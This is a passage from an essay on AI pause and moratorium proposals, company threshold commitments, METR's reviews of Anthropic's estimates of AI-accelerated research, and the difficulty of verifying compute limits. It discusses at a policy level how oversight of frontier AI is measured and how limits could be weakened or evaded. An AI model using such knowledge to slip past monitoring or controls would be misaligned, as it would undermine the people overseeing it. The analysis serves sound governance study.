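The 2023 letter set a length for the pause but no test for restarting. Its signatories wanted protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", yet companies could have waited six months and resumed with poor protocols or none. The 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, but no date for checking them and no way to measure consensus or support. Lander and colleagues left the same gap in their conditions for heritable genome editing.

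The 2025 statement also leaves the intermediate steps unclear. Nobody has built superintelligence, and a company could come close through a series of ordinary improvements. The draft treaty addresses this by limiting computation, which inspectors can estimate more easily than they can measure dangerous ability. The treaty's exit condition is still vague, but it would at least create a body to interpret that condition.

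*What's in a Pause?*, a contribution to a 2023 online debate, made many of these criticisms early. It supported restrictions on dangerous AI but no concrete proposal for a pause, because there were no clear criteria, no agreement among the necessary countries and no way to monitor compliance. It warned that a voluntary six-month pause might only be a "smokescreen" for companies that continued their work and released it slightly later.

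The author instead wanted every country to pass a law that would take effect in 2025 and ban training or deploying systems larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. Regulators would later relax the rules for particular types of system as experts became convinced that they were safe. This is a clever default, because governments could not allow development to continue simply by failing to create the regulator. It would also have been risky, because if governments had passed the laws and then failed to agree on a regulator, they would have created a de facto ban.

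### Company thresholds

Several AI companies have promised to test their models for dangerous skills, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to adopt stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. If a company also promises to stop until the safeguards are ready, it has in effect announced a moratorium that starts only when the danger appears.

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the general commitment, keeping the possibility of delay mainly for cases where it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's April 2025 framework came closer to a firm commitment. OpenAI would halt further development at its "critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it could relax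 its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A company has good reason to want these exceptions, since stopping alone could ruin it without making anyone safer. But the exceptions make the promises least reliable when competition is fiercest, which is probably when a pause would be most useful.

### Judging a threshold from inside

The company usually also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, check its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The fear is that AI could start improving AI faster than people can develop safeguards.

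In the first check, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger, and considered a survey of staff weak evidence. In August Anthropic rated the risk low again. A blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models did so well that the tests could no longer show much improvement.

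Much depended on whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the answer in the public version of the August report was "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

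On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its policy allows either basis, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without conceding that the August report was wrong.

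This is not evidence that Anthropic acted in bad faith, because the measurements are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's 11-week investigation, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies gave 1.4. An honest company and an honest critic could therefore disagree about whether a threshold of two had been met.

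A company that wants to stop before a danger point should therefore set its trigger well below that point. Suppose the danger point is a factor of two and the true figure could be 1.45 times the central estimate, as it would be if METR's highest figure were right. The company would then have to act once its central estimate reached about 1.4. This would cause some false alarms, but if the company waited for a clear measurement of two, it would probably act too late.

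Outsiders cannot easily check the decision either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible because competitors would value an account of how AI speeds up research. Still, because of the redactions, the public has to trust METR, which could criticise Anthropic's judgement but not overrule it. A government agency with a duty of confidentiality could see the same evidence and make a binding decision.

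### Rivals, inspectors and better algorithms

The most common objection to a pause is that rivals would continue. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that one laboratory pausing alone would only change who led the field. This is a good argument against most unilateral pauses, but it is much weaker against an agreement between the leading developers. In the discussion under *What's in a Pause?*, one participant replied that Russia, Iran and North Korea do not make advanced chips and are not close to the best AI systems, so a moratorium could begin without them. Starting one without China would be harder, so both the draft treaty and the data-centre proposal depend on its agreement.

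Participants would also want proof that the others had stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the scale of the computing infrastructure complicates monitoring. But scale also makes data centres easier to detect, because one that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Inspectors could fairly easily confirm that a country had stopped building new data centres, but a limit on construction would leave developers free to use their existing chips however they like. A limit on training would be much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to tell whether those chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

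Better algorithms could undermine either limit. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, developers could train an equally capable model with about 1/180 of the computation. The draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations would then have to fall to about 5.5 × 10²¹ to have the same effect, which is below the level at which the treaty would initially start monitoring.

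A pause might slow this progress in algorithms, since researchers often need large experiments to find out which ideas work. But it might instead speed up progress by making efficiency the only way to improve. MIRI's researchers would therefore ban some research on algorithms too. That would make the moratorium more effective, but inspectors would have to monitor ideas and small experiments as well as large buildings. Algorithmic progress is less of a problem for a short pause, because six months of it at the same rate would reduce the computation needed by a factor of only about 1.7.

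Chips that accumulate during a pause pose a related danger, since developers could use them all at once when it ended and cause a sudden jump in AI ability. Regulators could avoid this by relaxing the limit in steps, as NIH did with its recombinant DNA rules, and testing the new models at each step. But a mistake at any step could be much more serious with AI than with recombinant DNA.

### Could a pause ever end?

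People who expect large benefits from AI worry that a temporary ban would become permanent. Broad scientific consensus, as a condition for lifting a ban, would be hard to meet because some prominent researchers think superintelligence would be catastrophic and others think the danger is exaggerated. A few determined sceptics on either side could keep the question open for decades, and the delay could hold back very large benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs Anthropic and has an obvious interest in that forecast, but an unnecessary delay would do serious harm even if the benefit were much smaller.

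Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can reply that it should be permanent if nobody ever finds a safe way to build it. They can add that ordinary AI would stay in use, so society would keep some of the medical benefits. It is less clear whether enough evidence could arrive during the ban. Researchers can study safety on existing models, but the results may not carry over to systems far more capable than people. A moratorium that required proof about superintelligence itself could never end, but one that required reliable tests on successively stronger models might end, though it would have to allow those models to be built.

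A graded limit seems more defensible than either an open-ended ban or a six-month pause. Governments could set a term of a few years, require an independent report before it ended, and let developers move up one step if their models passed published tests. Governments would still face a difficult choice about whether the limit should lapse or continue by default when the term ended. Developers would have a reason to obstruct the report if the limit lapsed by default, and opponents of AI would if it continued.

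### From pausing to pacing

In 2026 some leading developers began to ask for a slowdown. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a June statement in which Anthropic said it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development. The company wanted systems that would let developers verify that others had stopped. In September Amodei went further and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he expected progress to "still seem fast".

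Jakub Pachocki, a leading researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). The slowdowns would therefore end once those standards existed, though someone would still have to write them and decide who meets them.

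Pacing is closer to the adjustable speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend than to a moratorium. Such a limit requires someone to measure speed, and METR's estimates for a single company varied widely. Anthropic might claim to have slowed down while a rival calculated that Anthropic had not. Limits on chips or electricity would be cruder but much easier to check.

The companies' motives are mixed, but that does not make their warning false. A developer near the front could benefit from rules that keep every company at its current position, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators.

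At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Amodei also disclosed a training delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A company's voluntary delay can show that slowing down is commercially possible, but it does not bind competitors, and the company can end it at any time.
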